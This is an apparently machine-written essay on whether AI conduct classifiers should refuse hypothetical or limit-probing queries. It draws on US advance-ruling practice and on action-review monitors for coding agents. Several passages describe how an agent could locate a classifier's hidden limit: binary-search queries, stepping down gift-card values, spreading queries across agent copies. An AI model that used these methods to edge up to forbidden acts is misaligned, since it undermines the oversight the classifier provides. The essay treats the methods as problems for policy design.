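# Refusing hypothetical and boundary-probing queries to an AI conduct classifier

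## Asking a classifier before acting

A conduct classifier is a model that takes a description of an act and returns a verdict, permitted or forbidden, that agents and enforcers rely on. Its main users are AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with many steps for a person or company, often with little supervision. These steps can include buying, selling, writing to people and moving money. When a step might break a rule, the agent can describe it to the classifier and wait for the verdict before acting.

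Under that arrangement, the agent can also ask about an act it has no plan to carry out, or submit fifty versions of one act that differ only in the price. Tax authorities received such requests long before AI agents existed, and they refuse them. They will tell a company how the law applies to a merger it intends to make, but not to a hypothetical one. Whether a conduct classifier should do the same depends partly on what its verdicts are for, and the best account of that comes from a theory about how groups of people keep order.

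### Why a group needs one source of verdicts

In *What is Law?*, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast modeled a community with no central enforcer, where only the other members' responses deter wrongdoers. Their account starts from the question of why people punish, whereas most accounts of norms start from why people comply.

Punishment here includes criticism, mockery, refusal to trade, and expulsion from the group, all of which require some effort or sacrifice from the punisher. A buyer who drops a dishonest supplier has to find another one, and if no other buyer does the same, the supplier is barely affected and the first buyer's effort is wasted. Each member therefore has reason to punish only when it expects enough others to punish the same conduct. Private opinions about right and wrong cannot create that expectation, because everyone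 knows they differ, but a single source of verdicts can if everyone knows that everyone else consults it. Such a source, called a *classification institution*, sorts acts into wrongful and not wrongful. Members direct their punishment accordingly, and self-interested people then avoid acts that would predictably be punished.

A classification institution does not need a building or a staff. In *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI researchers, Hadfield (2025) traced these institutions from discussion around a fire, through the elders and chieftains who settled disagreements once groups grew larger and more mixed, to modern courts and legislatures. On this account, their authority comes from common knowledge among members that everyone will look to the same place when deciding whom to punish. Hadfield and Weingast similarly argue that law is general, impersonal, stable and open in its process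 because scattered people can coordinate only on verdicts with those features.

A member weighing an act therefore uses the verdict to predict how everyone else will react, and everyone else uses it as a cue for when to react. The prediction is only useful if it comes before the act. Members also need verdicts to stay stable long enough to plan around, and anyone who plans considers more acts than they carry out. So far the theory supports answering early and often. But it also assumes that members are self-interested and avoid forbidden acts only because others would punish them. For such a member, a verdict on a neighboring act is as useful for getting as close as possible to a forbidden one as for staying well away from it.

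### Verdicts at run time

Human institutions may be hard for AI agents to interpret, and too slow for them. Hadfield gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. One day a vase stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its training didn't include vases. A human worker paid a dollar a box walks around the vase. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but the worker can imagine the consequences of breaking one. The employer might withhold the damages from the worker's pay or end the job, and the neighbors would think the worker an idiot. People fill the gaps in their instructions by predicting how those around them would classify an act. To help agents do something similar, Hadfield proposes institutions that supply classifications when an agent needs them, including through real-time classification APIs (interfaces through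 which one program can query another).

The most developed form of this idea is the Model Specification Institution. Its members would be ordinary citizens, experts or other stakeholders, chosen by a democratic procedure rather than by AI developers, much as the law governs who sits on a jury. The members would write and revise a document of standards, which the institution would turn into examples and reward models for training agents. The institution would also provide or support an interface that gives agents verdicts during a task. Hard questions could go to a human jury or to a model that predicts jury decisions, with a regular supply of real decisions to keep the predictions accurate.

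A retailers' association might set up such a body so that its members' agents all resist political pressure when they choose suppliers. A state might run another that agents could use to check whether a court order is valid. In one of the situations that motivate the proposal, a supplier that has delivered late tries to bribe the buying agent by offering to send cryptocurrency to the agent's own wallet in return for a new contract. In this and the other worked cases, the agent has an actual decision to make.

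Model Specification Institutions are still a proposal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists them among the institutions for AI agents that will be important to design, along with mechanisms for reputation, mediation and contracting. It adds that existing institutions may adapt too slowly to put such designs into practice.

### What already runs

The technical half of the idea is much further along than the institutional half. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They take a written policy and the text to classify as separate inputs, and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. If a developer edits the policy, the next verdict reflects the change. Older safety classifiers learn the line between safe and unsafe from thousands of labeled examples instead of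 a written policy, so changing that line requires retraining.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens (a few hundred words) in four parts: an instruction, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and a few short borderline examples. The model can output only 1 for a violation or 0 for none, or it can include the rule at issue and a brief rationale. The guide also advises policy writers to run a new policy through the model before adopting it, to find overly broad definitions and borderline cases. This means putting hypothetical cases to a classifier to find mistakes in a rule while they are still easy to fix. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) later added a set of ready-made policies for the same model.

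OpenAI acknowledges two weaknesses in gpt-oss-safeguard. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled samples can still outperform it, and reasoning through a policy takes time and computing power. The company therefore uses smaller, faster models to decide which content needs that reasoning. In some launches, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total compute. Both weaknesses matter for a conduct classifier. A wrong verdict on a borderline case can be mistaken for information about the rule, and a verdict that requires long reasoning costs money, though far less than an hour of a lawyer's time.

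gpt-oss-safeguard classifies text. Other systems judge actions, and these come closer to a conduct classifier. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes one for Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and has to request approval for anything that crosses the edge, such as a connection to a blocked network address. A second agent receives a compact transcript of the work so far and the exact action that Codex proposes, applies a written policy, and approves or denies the action with a rationale. A denial comes with an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the agent's turn.

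Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar check called auto mode. A classifier examines the agent's tool calls, the commands it issues to other software, before they run. Its rules are written in ordinary prose. Some block an action whatever the user wants, while others block it unless the user has asked for that specific action. A general request to clean up a code repository, for instance, does not authorize the agent to overwrite a branch's history. Such checks are becoming routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in an October 22, 2026 update that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

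Both of these systems judge an action when the agent attempts it. Nobody can ask Codex's reviewer about an approval that Codex is not seeking. The two systems therefore come close to the tax authorities' practice of ruling only on real plans, although their rules are not secret. OpenAI publishes its default policy, and a command in Claude Code prints the built-in rules. With gpt-oss-safeguard, by contrast, anyone who has the policy text and a copy of the model can privately test as many imaginary cases as they like. A rule against hypothetical queries can work only where somebody controls access to the classifier, or at least to the policy.

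All three show that a machine can read a rule and apply it to a new case in the time an agent has available. None of them is a classification institution in Hadfield and Weingast's sense, because a company or a user writes the policy for its own product and no wider community has agreed to punish based on the verdict.

### Advance rulings

An advance ruling is an authority's answer, before the act, on how its rules apply to that act. The letter ruling in US tax law is a good model. Under the procedure for 2026 in the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025), a taxpayer writes to the Internal Revenue Service before filing the tax return that covers the transaction. The request must include a complete statement of the facts, including the business reasons for the transaction, along with copies of the contracts, a fee and a statement under penalties of perjury. The IRS replies with a written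 determination that applies the tax laws to those specific facts. The taxpayer may rely on the ruling, within limits, and IRS examiners will use it when they look at the return. It does not apply to anyone else, and the IRS can revoke it if the ruling proves mistaken or the law changes. The transaction may already be complete or still be a proposal, but the proposal must be real, because the IRS refuses to rule on hypothetical situations.

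A letter ruling is the closest human equivalent of a run-time verdict. It commits one enforcer, the tax agency, in how it treats one taxpayer, whereas under the theory of classification institutions, a conduct classifier's verdict would coordinate many enforcers who have no commitment to one another. Any of them could ask the classifier the same question and expect the same answer.

### A present for the purchasing manager

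Suppose an AI agent handles customer relations for an office furniture supplier and is arranging a gift for a customer's purchasing manager. Gifts to people who choose suppliers range from ordinary courtesy to bribery, and the trade has a conduct classifier that separates the two by value. It permits gifts up to some whole-dollar amount, called the *limit*, and forbids anything above it. The limit is one of the 1,024 whole-dollar amounts from $0 to $1,023, and the agent does not know which.

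The classifier returns only a verdict, without a reason or a figure, as gpt-oss-safeguard does in its one-character setting. If the limit were $75, it would label a $75 bottle of wine permitted and a $76 bottle forbidden. Other firms in the trade consult the same classifier and stop dealing with a supplier that gives a forbidden gift.

Real verdicts on presents would depend on more than the price. A pen that is usually harmless may look improper if it is given in the week before the manager awards a contract. But it is realistic enough that the agent doesn't know the limit. If the classifier predicts what a jury would decide, the limit may be unwritten, and a trade body that wrote one down might prefer not to publish it.

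In the first of two queries, the agent has already sent this year's present and is drafting the supplier's gift guidelines. It asks for a verdict on a $200 watch for a retiring purchasing manager, choosing $200 because a retirement watch costs roughly that much. No customer's manager is about to retire, and the supplier has no plan to buy a watch. This is a *hypothetical query*, meaning one about an act the asker has no present plan to carry out.

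In the second, the supplier has told the agent to send a present this week and to make it as valuable as the classifier permits. The agent asks about a $512 hamper, which it will order if the verdict is favorable. It picked $512 because either verdict eliminates half of the 1,024 possible limits, and a few more such queries would narrow the range further. This is a *boundary-probing query*, one that the asker chooses to find out where the limit lies. The act it asks about may be planned, as it is here, or hypothetical.

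A query can be both hypothetical and boundary-probing, as it would be if the agent had no present to send and asked about the $512 hamper only to learn where the limit was. But each query in the cases above has only one of these properties, which is a problem for any classifier that copies the tax authorities. A classifier that refused hypothetical queries would turn away the agent that is drafting gift guidelines and answer the agent that is looking for the most expensive present it can get away with.

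## What makes a query hypothetical

Under section 6.12 of its procedure for 2026, the IRS will not rule "on alternative plans of proposed transactions or on hypothetical situations." It defines neither phrase. On many other subjects it refuses only "ordinarily," which leaves room for exceptions, but section 6.12 has no such qualifier.

Several other US authorities answer questions about planned conduct, and they all have some form of the *actual-transaction rule*, which requires a request to concern an act that the asker is doing or plans in good faith to do. They differ in what the asker has to show, which matters here because a classifier could check some of these things easily and others hardly at all.

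### Five versions of the rule

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act forbids bribing foreign officials to win business. Under the Department of Justice's *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Opinion Procedure*, a company may request an opinion only about an actual transaction to which it is a party. The transaction need not be agreed or under way, and in most cases the Department wants the request before the company commits itself. A senior officer responsible for the conduct signs the request and certifies that the disclosure is true and complete.

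The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, answers questions about a specific activity that the asker plans to do, or is already doing and intends to continue. Its regulation, *Requests for advisory opinions* (eCFR), excludes general questions of interpretation, hypothetical situations and questions about third parties. Representatives may ask on someone else's behalf but must disclose whom they represent.

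Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) write no-action letters, in which they tell a company that they would not recommend enforcement if it went ahead as described. The SEC's *Procedures Applicable to Requests for No-Action and Interpretive Letters* (1980) tells requesters to name every company and person involved and to keep to the problem at hand, without trying to cover every situation that might come up later. It says that staff will not answer letters about unnamed companies or hypothetical situations. The release does not require a company to state that it intends to go ahead.

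The strictest wording on intention comes from health care. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services gives opinions on the ban on kickbacks, which are payments for referring patients or business covered by a federal health program. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facts subject to advisory opinions* (2006), the arrangement must already exist or be one that the asker "in good faith plans to undertake." The Code's *Signed certifications by the requestor* (2006) requires the asker to sign a statement to that effect, which for a corporation means the signature of the chief executive or a comparable officer. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Opinions FAQ*, the office also refuses anonymous requests and questions about "model" arrangements, but it accepts draft documents or a detailed description when the final papers do not exist yet.

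These rules combine four conditions: a named asker who would take part in the act, a specific act, complete facts, and an intention to act. All five authorities require the first three in some form. They differ most over how an asker shows intention.

| Authority | Named asker | Specific act and facts | Evidence of intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS | A taxpayer whose own tax is at stake | One version of a transaction, with its contracts | Business reasons, stated under penalties of perjury; a check at audit |
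| Department of Justice | A party to the transaction | An actual transaction, with all relevant documents | Signature of the officer responsible for the conduct |
| Federal Election Commission | The person who would act, even if a representative asks | A specific activity, completely described | The asker's own account of its plans |
| SEC | Every company and person involved | The problem at hand | None required in the release |
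| HHS Office of Inspector General | A party to the arrangement | A detailed description, with drafts if necessary | A signed certification of a good-faith plan |

An action can meet one condition, being specific or being planned, without meeting the other. A furniture supplier could describe a $200 watch down to the engraving, name the manager who would receive it and give the date of the party, with no intention of buying it. Another supplier might be determined to send its customers something in December but have no idea what. People would call a question about either gift hypothetical.

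A classifier can tell from a query how detailed it is, but not whether the asker intends to act, because someone with no such intention could write the same words. Human authorities have the same difficulty, but for them the detail is some evidence of intention. The IRS perjury statement covers only the facts of the request, not the taxpayer's plans. Still, a taxpayer who made up a merger would also have to make up the business reasons and contracts and then swear to them, and few people would go to that trouble. An AI agent could draft the papers for forty imaginary mergers in an afternoon, so complete facts are weak evidence that it intends to carry out any of them.

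### What counts as a plan

Most askers will act only if the authority does not object. One could argue that such an asker has no plan yet, and that its question is therefore hypothetical.

The health regulators reject that argument. In its certification to the inspector general, a requester may add that it plans to go ahead only if the opinion is favorable. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the US Medicare agency, has a similar certification for opinions on another health-care law. The version in FindLaw's *Certification* allows the plan to depend on favorable opinions from both CMS and the inspector general.

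When the HHS Office of Inspector General was settling its rules, some health-care businesses objected to certifying any intention. They argued that an opinion might be part of an early feasibility study and that deals fall through for many reasons. The office's *Medicare and State Health Care Programs* (1998) kept the certification as a safeguard against misuse, but it allows an asker to abandon a certified plan for legitimate business reasons that the asker could not reasonably have foreseen when signing, such as the loss of an investor or of financing.

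Together, these allowances come close to a definition. An asker plans an act in good faith if, when it asks, it will go ahead after a favorable answer unless something it could not reasonably have foreseen intervenes. Its response to an unfavorable answer doesn't matter, since both honest and dishonest askers might then give up.

By this definition, the agent that asked about a $512 hamper had a good-faith plan because it was going to order the hamper if the classifier permitted it, even though it chose the figure to learn about the limit. If it would instead have responded to a favorable verdict by asking about a $768 hamper, it would have had no plan to buy the $512 one, and a certification would have been false.

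A company is certain to sell a division but hasn't decided whether to sell the division's shares or its assets. The facts of both sales are complete, but the IRS still refuses to rule on both because they are alternative plans. The health regulators' definition leads to the same result, because the company cannot promise to go ahead with both versions if it gets favorable answers.

The company may still be able to get answers on both by asking about one and then the other. If the IRS expects to rule unfavorably, it tells the taxpayer and lets them withdraw the request. It will also say whether minor changes would bring a favorable ruling, but it won't suggest precise changes that would materially alter the form of the deal. A taxpayer who submits a new request must disclose any earlier one on the same or a similar issue. The HHS Office of Inspector General also allows minor revisions while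 it considers a request, and may suggest that a requester who wants major revisions withdraw and submit a new request.

Slow responses keep requesters from testing many versions. The inspector general has 60 days to issue an opinion, and that period can pause while the office waits for information. The Department of Justice has 30 days from a complete request. A company with a closing date can revise and resubmit its request perhaps two or three times. But a classifier answers in seconds, so banning questions about two versions at once accomplishes very little if the agent can ask about them one after the other.

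**Single issues within a real transaction.** The IRS ordinarily rules on a whole transaction or not at all. *Rev. Proc. 2026-21* (2026) describes several changes to this policy for certain corporate transactions, including spin-offs, reorganizations and transfers to controlled companies. A pilot program in 2009 let taxpayers ask about a single issue in a spin-off. In 2013 the IRS stopped ruling on whether these transactions qualified for their tax treatment and ruled only on significant issues within them. It partly reversed that change for spin-offs in 2017, and in 2024 it ended single-issue rulings. After taxpayers and their advisers asked for them back, the IRS restored them for requests it received after May 5, 2026.

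The taxpayer must state the issue as narrowly as possible, and the answer must be necessary to determine some element of the transaction's tax treatment. The request must also describe the transaction and show where the issue arises in it, which keeps the issue from being an abstract question of law. The taxpayer also represents, to the best of its knowledge, that the transaction otherwise meets the requirements of the relevant section of the tax code. The IRS gives no opinion on whether it does, so its answer takes the form "if everything else qualifies, this step is treated as follows."

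A request can be narrow and rest on an assumption without being hypothetical, as long as it concerns a planned deal. For example, an agent about to send a purchasing manager a present could assume that the present's price is acceptable and ask only whether the week before a contract award is a bad time to send it.

### The word CMS deleted

CMS had to deal with the vagueness of "hypothetical". It administers the physician self-referral law, often called the Stark Law, which bars doctors from referring Medicare patients for certain services to a business they have a financial relationship with, unless an exception applies. Intent is irrelevant, so a hospital that misreads an exception in good faith can still owe a lot of money. Hospitals and doctors therefore have good reason to ask in advance.

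CMS described its advisory opinion system in the Federal Register (2019), along with the public's comments and its replies. It had issued 31 opinions in more than 20 years, and 15 of those concerned a single temporary ban on referrals to specialty hospitals. The rule at that time excluded requests that presented "a general question of interpretation," posed "a hypothetical situation" or involved the activities of third parties. When CMS asked the public in June 2018 how to lighten the burden of the law, it did not ask about advisory opinions in particular, but it received complaints about them, including from some commenters who considered the limits on acceptable questions unreasonable.

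CMS first proposed a modest change, requiring a request to "relate to" an existing or planned arrangement rather than "involve" one. Many commenters urged CMS to accept hypotheticals and general questions as well. Some wanted an answer before they spent time and money drafting an arrangement. Others feared that if they waited until an arrangement was in place, they might already be breaking the law. One commenter argued that the distinction between a planned arrangement and a general question was abstract and favored form over substance, and that anyone CMS turned away had no chance to dispute the decision.

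In the final rule of November 15, 2019, CMS refused to widen the range of questions it would answer. It read the statute as covering only specific referrals under specific facts, and it expected that hypotheticals could overwhelm the agency. But it acknowledged that its terms "may lack sufficient clarity" and that people were confused about how it distinguished planned arrangements from hypothetical ones, so it deleted "general question of interpretation" and "hypothetical situation" from the rule. The change took effect on January 1, 2020, as the law firm Dorsey & Whitney noted in *CMS Finalizes Changes to the Stark Advisory Opinion Regulations* (2019).

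The eCFR's *Advisory opinions relating to physician referrals*, as current in June 2026, still requires a request to concern an existing arrangement or one into which the asker "in good faith, specifically plans to enter." CMS had considered dropping the certification of intent, since lying to an agency is already a federal crime, but most commenters found it appropriate, and CMS kept it. CMS also added a ground for refusing a request, which applies when the request does not describe the arrangement in enough detail and the asker fails to supply more in time.

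CMS gave two examples of questions it would still refuse: whether generic noncompete clauses take into account the volume or value of a doctor's referrals, and whether various pay formulas, considered in the abstract, do. Neither question concerns a particular arrangement between particular parties. CMS also said that an arrangement is not hypothetical merely because nobody has entered into it yet. People can send general questions to a free email inbox, where staff help them find existing guidance.

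The deletion thus barely changed which questions CMS would answer, but it made the rule easier to follow. "Hypothetical" had covered two different defects, a lack of detail and a lack of intention, and an asker who received a refusal could not tell which one to correct. The current rule treats them separately. A policy for a conduct classifier could do the same, because an instruction only to refuse hypotheticals would not specify which defect the writer meant. That would still leave open what it means for an AI agent to have a specific, good-faith plan.

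### Three hundred candidate presents

Suppose the furniture supplier tells its agent to send a purchasing manager a present this week. The agent draws up 300 candidates that differ in item, price and delivery date. It plans to submit them all to the classifier, discard the forbidden ones and compare the rest. At this point it plans to send a present, but not any particular one. Because it will send only one, at least 299 of the candidates, which a tax official would call alternative plans, would go unsent even if the classifier permitted them all.

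The agent can comply by ranking the candidate gifts first, asking about its favorite, and moving to the next only if the verdict is unfavorable. Each query then concerns a gift the agent would really send. This wastes some effort, since the agent has to work out and compare gifts it may not be allowed to give. Commenters made much the same complaint when they asked CMS to answer questions before they had drafted an arrangement.

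It also doesn't stop probing. Suppose the presents are gift cards, available in every whole-dollar amount up to $1,023, and the supplier wants to give the most valuable one the classifier permits. Its agent asks about the $1,023 card, then the $1,022 card, and so on down, and buys the first one permitted. That card is worth exactly the limit, so the agent has found the limit without making a hypothetical query. It could have truthfully signed the inspector general's certification for every query.

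For less straightforward agents, the classifier's operator would need evidence of intention beyond the agent's word, such as the agent's task. The approval system in OpenAI's Codex already receives a transcript of the work so far, and a conduct classifier could receive one too. The transcript would show that one agent had instructions to send a present this week and that another was only drafting gift guidelines. But the instructions wouldn't show which present the agent intended to send, and 300 candidates would all fit them.

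The task may also belong to more than one agent. If the supplier gives the job to ten copies of the agent, each could sincerely plan a different present while the supplier intends to send only one. The election regulators' requirement that a representative disclose its principal suggests judging the query by what the supplier plans rather than what each copy plans. The IRS similarly asks about requests on the same issue from related companies.

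Commitments are another kind of evidence, but if the supplier had to pay for the hamper before asking, the verdict would come too late to help it decide. This is presumably why the Justice Department does not insist on a signed contract. Weaker commitments may be more useful. The inspector general wants a signature from someone with authority to bind the asker, and a classifier could check whether the agent has authority to carry out the act it describes. For example, an agent with a spending cap of $100 cannot be planning to buy a $512 hamper. A completed order form proves nothing, because the agent can fill one in for each of the 300 candidates.

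The agent's later actions are better evidence of whether a query was hypothetical. When the IRS examines a return, it checks whether the taxpayer carried out the transaction substantially as proposed. A classifier's operator could likewise compare favorable verdicts with what the agent later did. One unsent gift means little, since the manager might have changed jobs. But if an agent got favorable verdicts on forty gifts for one manager and sent only one, it cannot have been planning to send most of them. Unfavorable verdicts provide no evidence either way. The coding agents' approval checks avoid the problem because a favorable verdict allows an action the agent is already attempting.

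Evidence from later acts has two weaknesses. It arrives only after the classifier has answered, so it cannot screen the first series of queries. It also would not expose the agent that asked about smaller and smaller gift cards until one was approved, because that agent's record would show one favorable verdict and one matching gift.

### Planned or unplanned, probing or not

Whether an act is planned depends on what the asker will do after a favorable verdict, and whether a query is boundary-probing depends on why the asker chose to ask about that act. Two agents could send the classifier identical questions about a $512 hamper and differ in both respects.

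| | Probing | Not probing |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned** | The agent asks about the $512 hamper to narrow down the limit, and will order it if permitted. | The agent has chosen a $40 box of chocolates for a manager and asks whether it may send it. |
| **Unplanned** | The agent has no present to send. It asks about the $512 hamper only to learn where the limit is. | The agent asks about the $200 retirement watch for its gift guidelines. |

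A rule that requires an actual transaction refuses queries from agents that have none planned, while the worry is about agents that probe to see how close they can get to the limit. The rule would stop most probing only if the agents that probe usually had no transaction planned, but an agent with orders to get as much as the classifier allows always has one planned.

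## Why agencies refuse hypotheticals, and which reasons apply to a machine

Agencies that refuse hypothetical questions mostly say they worry that they would lack the facts, staff or legal authority to answer well. A conduct classifier is fast, cheap to run and under different constraints, so some of these reasons don't apply to it. Others still do, but they count equally against answering queries about real plans.

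### Facts that nobody mentioned

When the HHS Office of Inspector General was finalizing its rules in 1998, several commenters asked it for opinions on "model" arrangements that many businesses could copy. The office refused, partly because it thought it impossible to "identify all hypothetical factors that might lead to different results." Under the kickback law, a lot depends on who the parties are. The analysis of a joint venture, for instance, may change if its investors can refer patients to it. The office also described a group of surgeons who ask about a planned surgical center before every investor has committed. If an investor who can't refer patients drops out and one who can joins instead, the opinion may become meaningless. CMS gave much the same reason for not ruling on general arrangements.

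One omitted fact can indeed reverse a verdict. That justifies refusing incomplete descriptions, but a hypothetical description can be complete. An agent asking about an imaginary retirement watch can specify the price, the date and whether the manager will have any further say over purchases. Real plans often have gaps. The inspector general accepts some requests that leave out the names of hundreds of participants, such as the doctors in a managed care network, but the opinion may not protect the requester if those people differ from the description in an important way.

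A real plan does have one advantage, because somebody can look up the missing facts. If an official asks whether the retiring manager will stay on as a consultant, a supplier with an actual manager in mind can find out. An agent that is only drafting gift guidelines has to make up an answer or ask about both possibilities, but for guidelines, asking about both is probably right.

The inspector general's office does decide hypothetical cases when it writes safe harbors, which are regulations that protect certain payment practices from prosecution. Its 1998 rule described them as covering "generalized, hypothetical arrangements." Because the facts of a particular case are missing, a safe harbor lists the conditions that an arrangement must meet. A classifier could similarly return the assumptions behind its verdict, so that the agent drafting guidelines would learn that a $200 watch is acceptable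 if the manager has no more contracts to award. A classifier that outputs a single character can't state its assumptions, and it will return a verdict even when the description lacks a decisive fact that an official would write back to ask for.

Language models' verdicts can also change when the facts stay the same. *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), a study of language models as interpreters of legal texts, found that changing a question's format could lead a model to a very different conclusion. The models' answers also correlated only weakly to moderately with people's judgments. Newer models may be more consistent, but a conduct classifier's consistency would need to be demonstrated, since agents will describe the same hamper in many different ways.

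Unstable verdicts are a poor reason to refuse hypothetical queries in particular. If a classifier permits an $80 "hamper" but forbids an $80 "gift basket," the error does more damage when an agent is about to send one than when the query is hypothetical. The easiest way to discover the error is to submit both descriptions and compare the verdicts, which requires at least one hypothetical query.

### Too many questions

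In 2019, CMS feared that hypotheticals could overwhelm it, even though it had issued only 31 opinions in more than 20 years. That count excludes withdrawn requests and is a poor guide to how many questions people would have asked under looser rules. CMS acknowledged in the Federal Register that its own restrictions might have kept people away. The number of real arrangements also limits how many questions people can ask about them, but hypotheticals have no such limit.

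Each opinion takes the time of experienced staff and lawyers, for which CMS decided to charge $220 an hour. CMS also has to consult the Department of Justice and the inspector general. Many commenters who wanted answers to hypotheticals accepted that the number of requests might rise significantly, and suggested extra fees and better screening to keep out frivolous ones. One would support the fees only if they paid for faster opinions and for answers to hypotheticals. CMS adopted the hourly fee but still refused hypotheticals, partly because it read the statute narrowly.

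In 1998, the inspector general considered one commenter's argument that the trouble and expense of a request would deter people with no real plan, making the certification of good faith unnecessary. The office disagreed, although its fees at the time generally ran from $1,500 to $3,000. It wanted the certification so that its staff would spend their time on "real concerns of legitimate requestors."

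A classifier's verdict costs far less than that, but agents can also produce questions far more cheaply than lawyers can, so the total could still be large. OpenAI's experience with safety reasoning suggests that checking against a written policy can take up a noticeable share of a company's computing power. But the computing bill depends on the number and length of queries, not on what the askers intend. Answering the supplier's agent, which has 300 candidate presents and a real order to send one, costs as much as answering an agent with 300 imaginary presents. A fee per query or a cap on the number of queries would restrain both without requiring the operator to investigate anyone's plans.

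Human judgment remains scarce, however. In Hadfield's proposed Model Specification Institution, hard questions could go to a human jury. Suppose that 1,000 suppliers each submit 300 candidate presents and that one query in a hundred is hard enough for the jury. The jury would receive 3,000 cases, although the suppliers will send only 1,000 presents in total. CMS's worry applies fully to such a jury. The operator could reasonably reserve it for acts that someone is about to carry out and have the model answer all other queries by predicting the jury's decision.

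### Whom an answer protects

An opinion from the inspector general legally binds both the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the party that requested it, in civil and criminal matters. The HHS Office of Inspector General relied on this when it refused to give opinions to trade associations. Commenters had argued that an association could ask on behalf of members who lacked the resources to ask themselves. The office replied that it could not easily see how such an opinion would bind members who adopted the arrangement later. It raised the same objection to giving opinions on model arrangements, and added that a business copying an approved arrangement would invariably differ from it in some way.

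CMS, which belongs to the same department, started from the same position but gave up much of it in 2019. Under the rule in the Federal Register, a favorable opinion protects every party to the arrangement, whether or not they joined the request. CMS also will not pursue sanctions under the self-referral law against the parties to a different arrangement if it considers the two arrangements indistinguishable in all material aspects. Anyone else may treat the opinion as guidance that doesn't bind CMS.

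An authority can therefore attach protection to a set of facts rather than to the person who asked. CMS thought this was safer under the self-referral law, which ignores intent, than under the kickback law, which depends on it. Two suppliers could send identical hampers, one as thanks for past business and the other as a bribe.

A conduct classifier would have to attach its verdicts to descriptions from the start, because every firm has to be able to ask the same question and get the same answer. A furniture trade association could ask whether its members may send customers a $40 box of chocolates at New Year. Any member that later sent such a box could cite the verdict, and other firms would only have to check that the gift matched the description. If the sender's purpose mattered, the description would have to include it, and that would be harder to check. Either way, the association could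 ask before any member had planned a gift, so the inspector general's difficulty is no reason for a classifier to refuse.

### Making rules by answering questions

An agency that answers enough questions can end up making law without following the procedure for it. Congress guarded against this when it gave the Federal Election Commission (FEC) the power to issue advisory opinions. Under what is now 52 U.S.C. § 30108, an opinion must concern a specific transaction or activity. To introduce a legal rule that is not already in the statute, the FEC must propose a regulation, which Congress can review.

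In *Concurrence in Advisory Opinion 1999-11*, Wold, Elliott and Mason, three of the six FEC commissioners, described how wording in one opinion can be extended beyond the facts it addressed. A 1990 FEC opinion used the phrase "campaign-related," which does not appear in the campaign finance statute. The FEC and its staff later treated the phrase as a test and applied it to other kinds of activity. The three commissioners wanted each opinion to rest on the statute, the regulations and the facts of the request, without discussing facts that were absent. They also doubted that broader discussion helped anyone, since a warning that unspecified "other factors" might matter gives people little to act on.

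The best-known fight over these limits began on November 18, 2003, with a long letter from a Republican-allied political committee called Americans for a Better Country (ABC). Federal law caps what a person may give to influence a federal election and bars corporations and unions from contributing. ABC wanted to use soft money, which falls outside those restrictions, for a voter turnout campaign to help re-elect President George W. Bush. According to Fox News' *Proliferating 527 Groups Spark Ire of Reformers*, the group had not begun raising funds. One of its founders, Craig Shirley, said he and other Republicans had started it to compete with liberal groups and had asked for a ruling because they "would like to play."

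In *Advisory Opinion Request*, ABC's treasurer, Davis (2003), asked dozens of questions, many of them small variations on one another. Davis asked whether ABC could tell the chair of the Republican National Committee that it existed, and whether it could discuss its goals, target states or budget. Other questions asked whether it would matter if the ABC official in that conversation had worked for the national committee until the November 2002 election, until February 2003, or only until October 31, 2002, just before the new campaign finance law took effect. Davis also asked whether the law would treat the conversation differently if it took place more than 120 days before an election. Together, these are boundary-probing queries, although ABC may well have planned such a conversation.

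In its *AOR 2003-37 Comment* (2003), the Center for Responsive Politics, a watchdog group, described some of the questions as hypothetical "what if" inquiries rather than questions about planned activity, and suggested that the FEC might be entitled to disregard them. The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2003-37* (2004), issued on February 19, answered only some of the questions.

| What ABC asked | The FEC's response |
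|---|---|
| May large individual donations pay for a broadcast ad calling the president a strong leader? (Script attached) | No. ABC must use only money raised within the federal limits. |
| May corporate and union money pay for "issue ads" in the last 60 days before an election? (No script) | Refused as hypothetical |
| Would certain hires, or talks with party officials, count as coordinating with a party or candidate? | Refused as hypothetical without more specific information |
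| May someone who gives ABC $10 million also hold a fundraiser for the president? | Refused because it concerns a third party |
| May soft money pay for voter drives that name no candidate? | In part, under an existing formula |

The first two rows show that the FEC called questions hypothetical because they lacked detail, without examining whether ABC really meant to go ahead. ABC might have been equally serious about both kinds of ad, but it had written only one of them. The FEC filled some gaps with stated assumptions instead of refusing to answer. Several of the planned activities would have become contributions to a candidate if ABC had coordinated them with the candidate's campaign, so the FEC assumed that it would not. The refusals did cut off the series of questions about the party chair, but only because those questions were too vague.

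The angriest opposition concerned a question that the FEC had agreed to answer. Its staff's draft would have required ABC to use only money within the federal limits to pay for any public communication that promoted, supported, attacked or opposed a federal candidate. Congress had written that standard for political parties and candidates. America Coming Together (2004), a Democratic group with similar plans, objected that extending it to independent groups created a new rule, which the FEC could do only by regulation, if at all. The FEC's chairman agreed in *Second Alternative Draft, Advisory Opinion 2003-37 (ABC)* (Smith, 2004). He pointed out that in a rulemaking the agency publishes its proposal, can hold hearings and can consider every available policy, whereas in an advisory opinion it works to a deadline and from one requester's facts.

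Many people outside the dispute expected the answer to affect them. The FEC's docket, *AO 2003-37*, lists a joint comment from 324 nonprofit organizations and separate letters from bodies such as the Oregon Food Bank. The Campaign Legal Center and Democracy 21 told the FEC that ABC's plans appeared nearly identical to America Coming Together's, so a ruling on one would affect the other. America Coming Together had its own request pending, which it withdrew about a week after the FEC answered ABC, according to Roll Call's *Armageddon Coming?* (2004).

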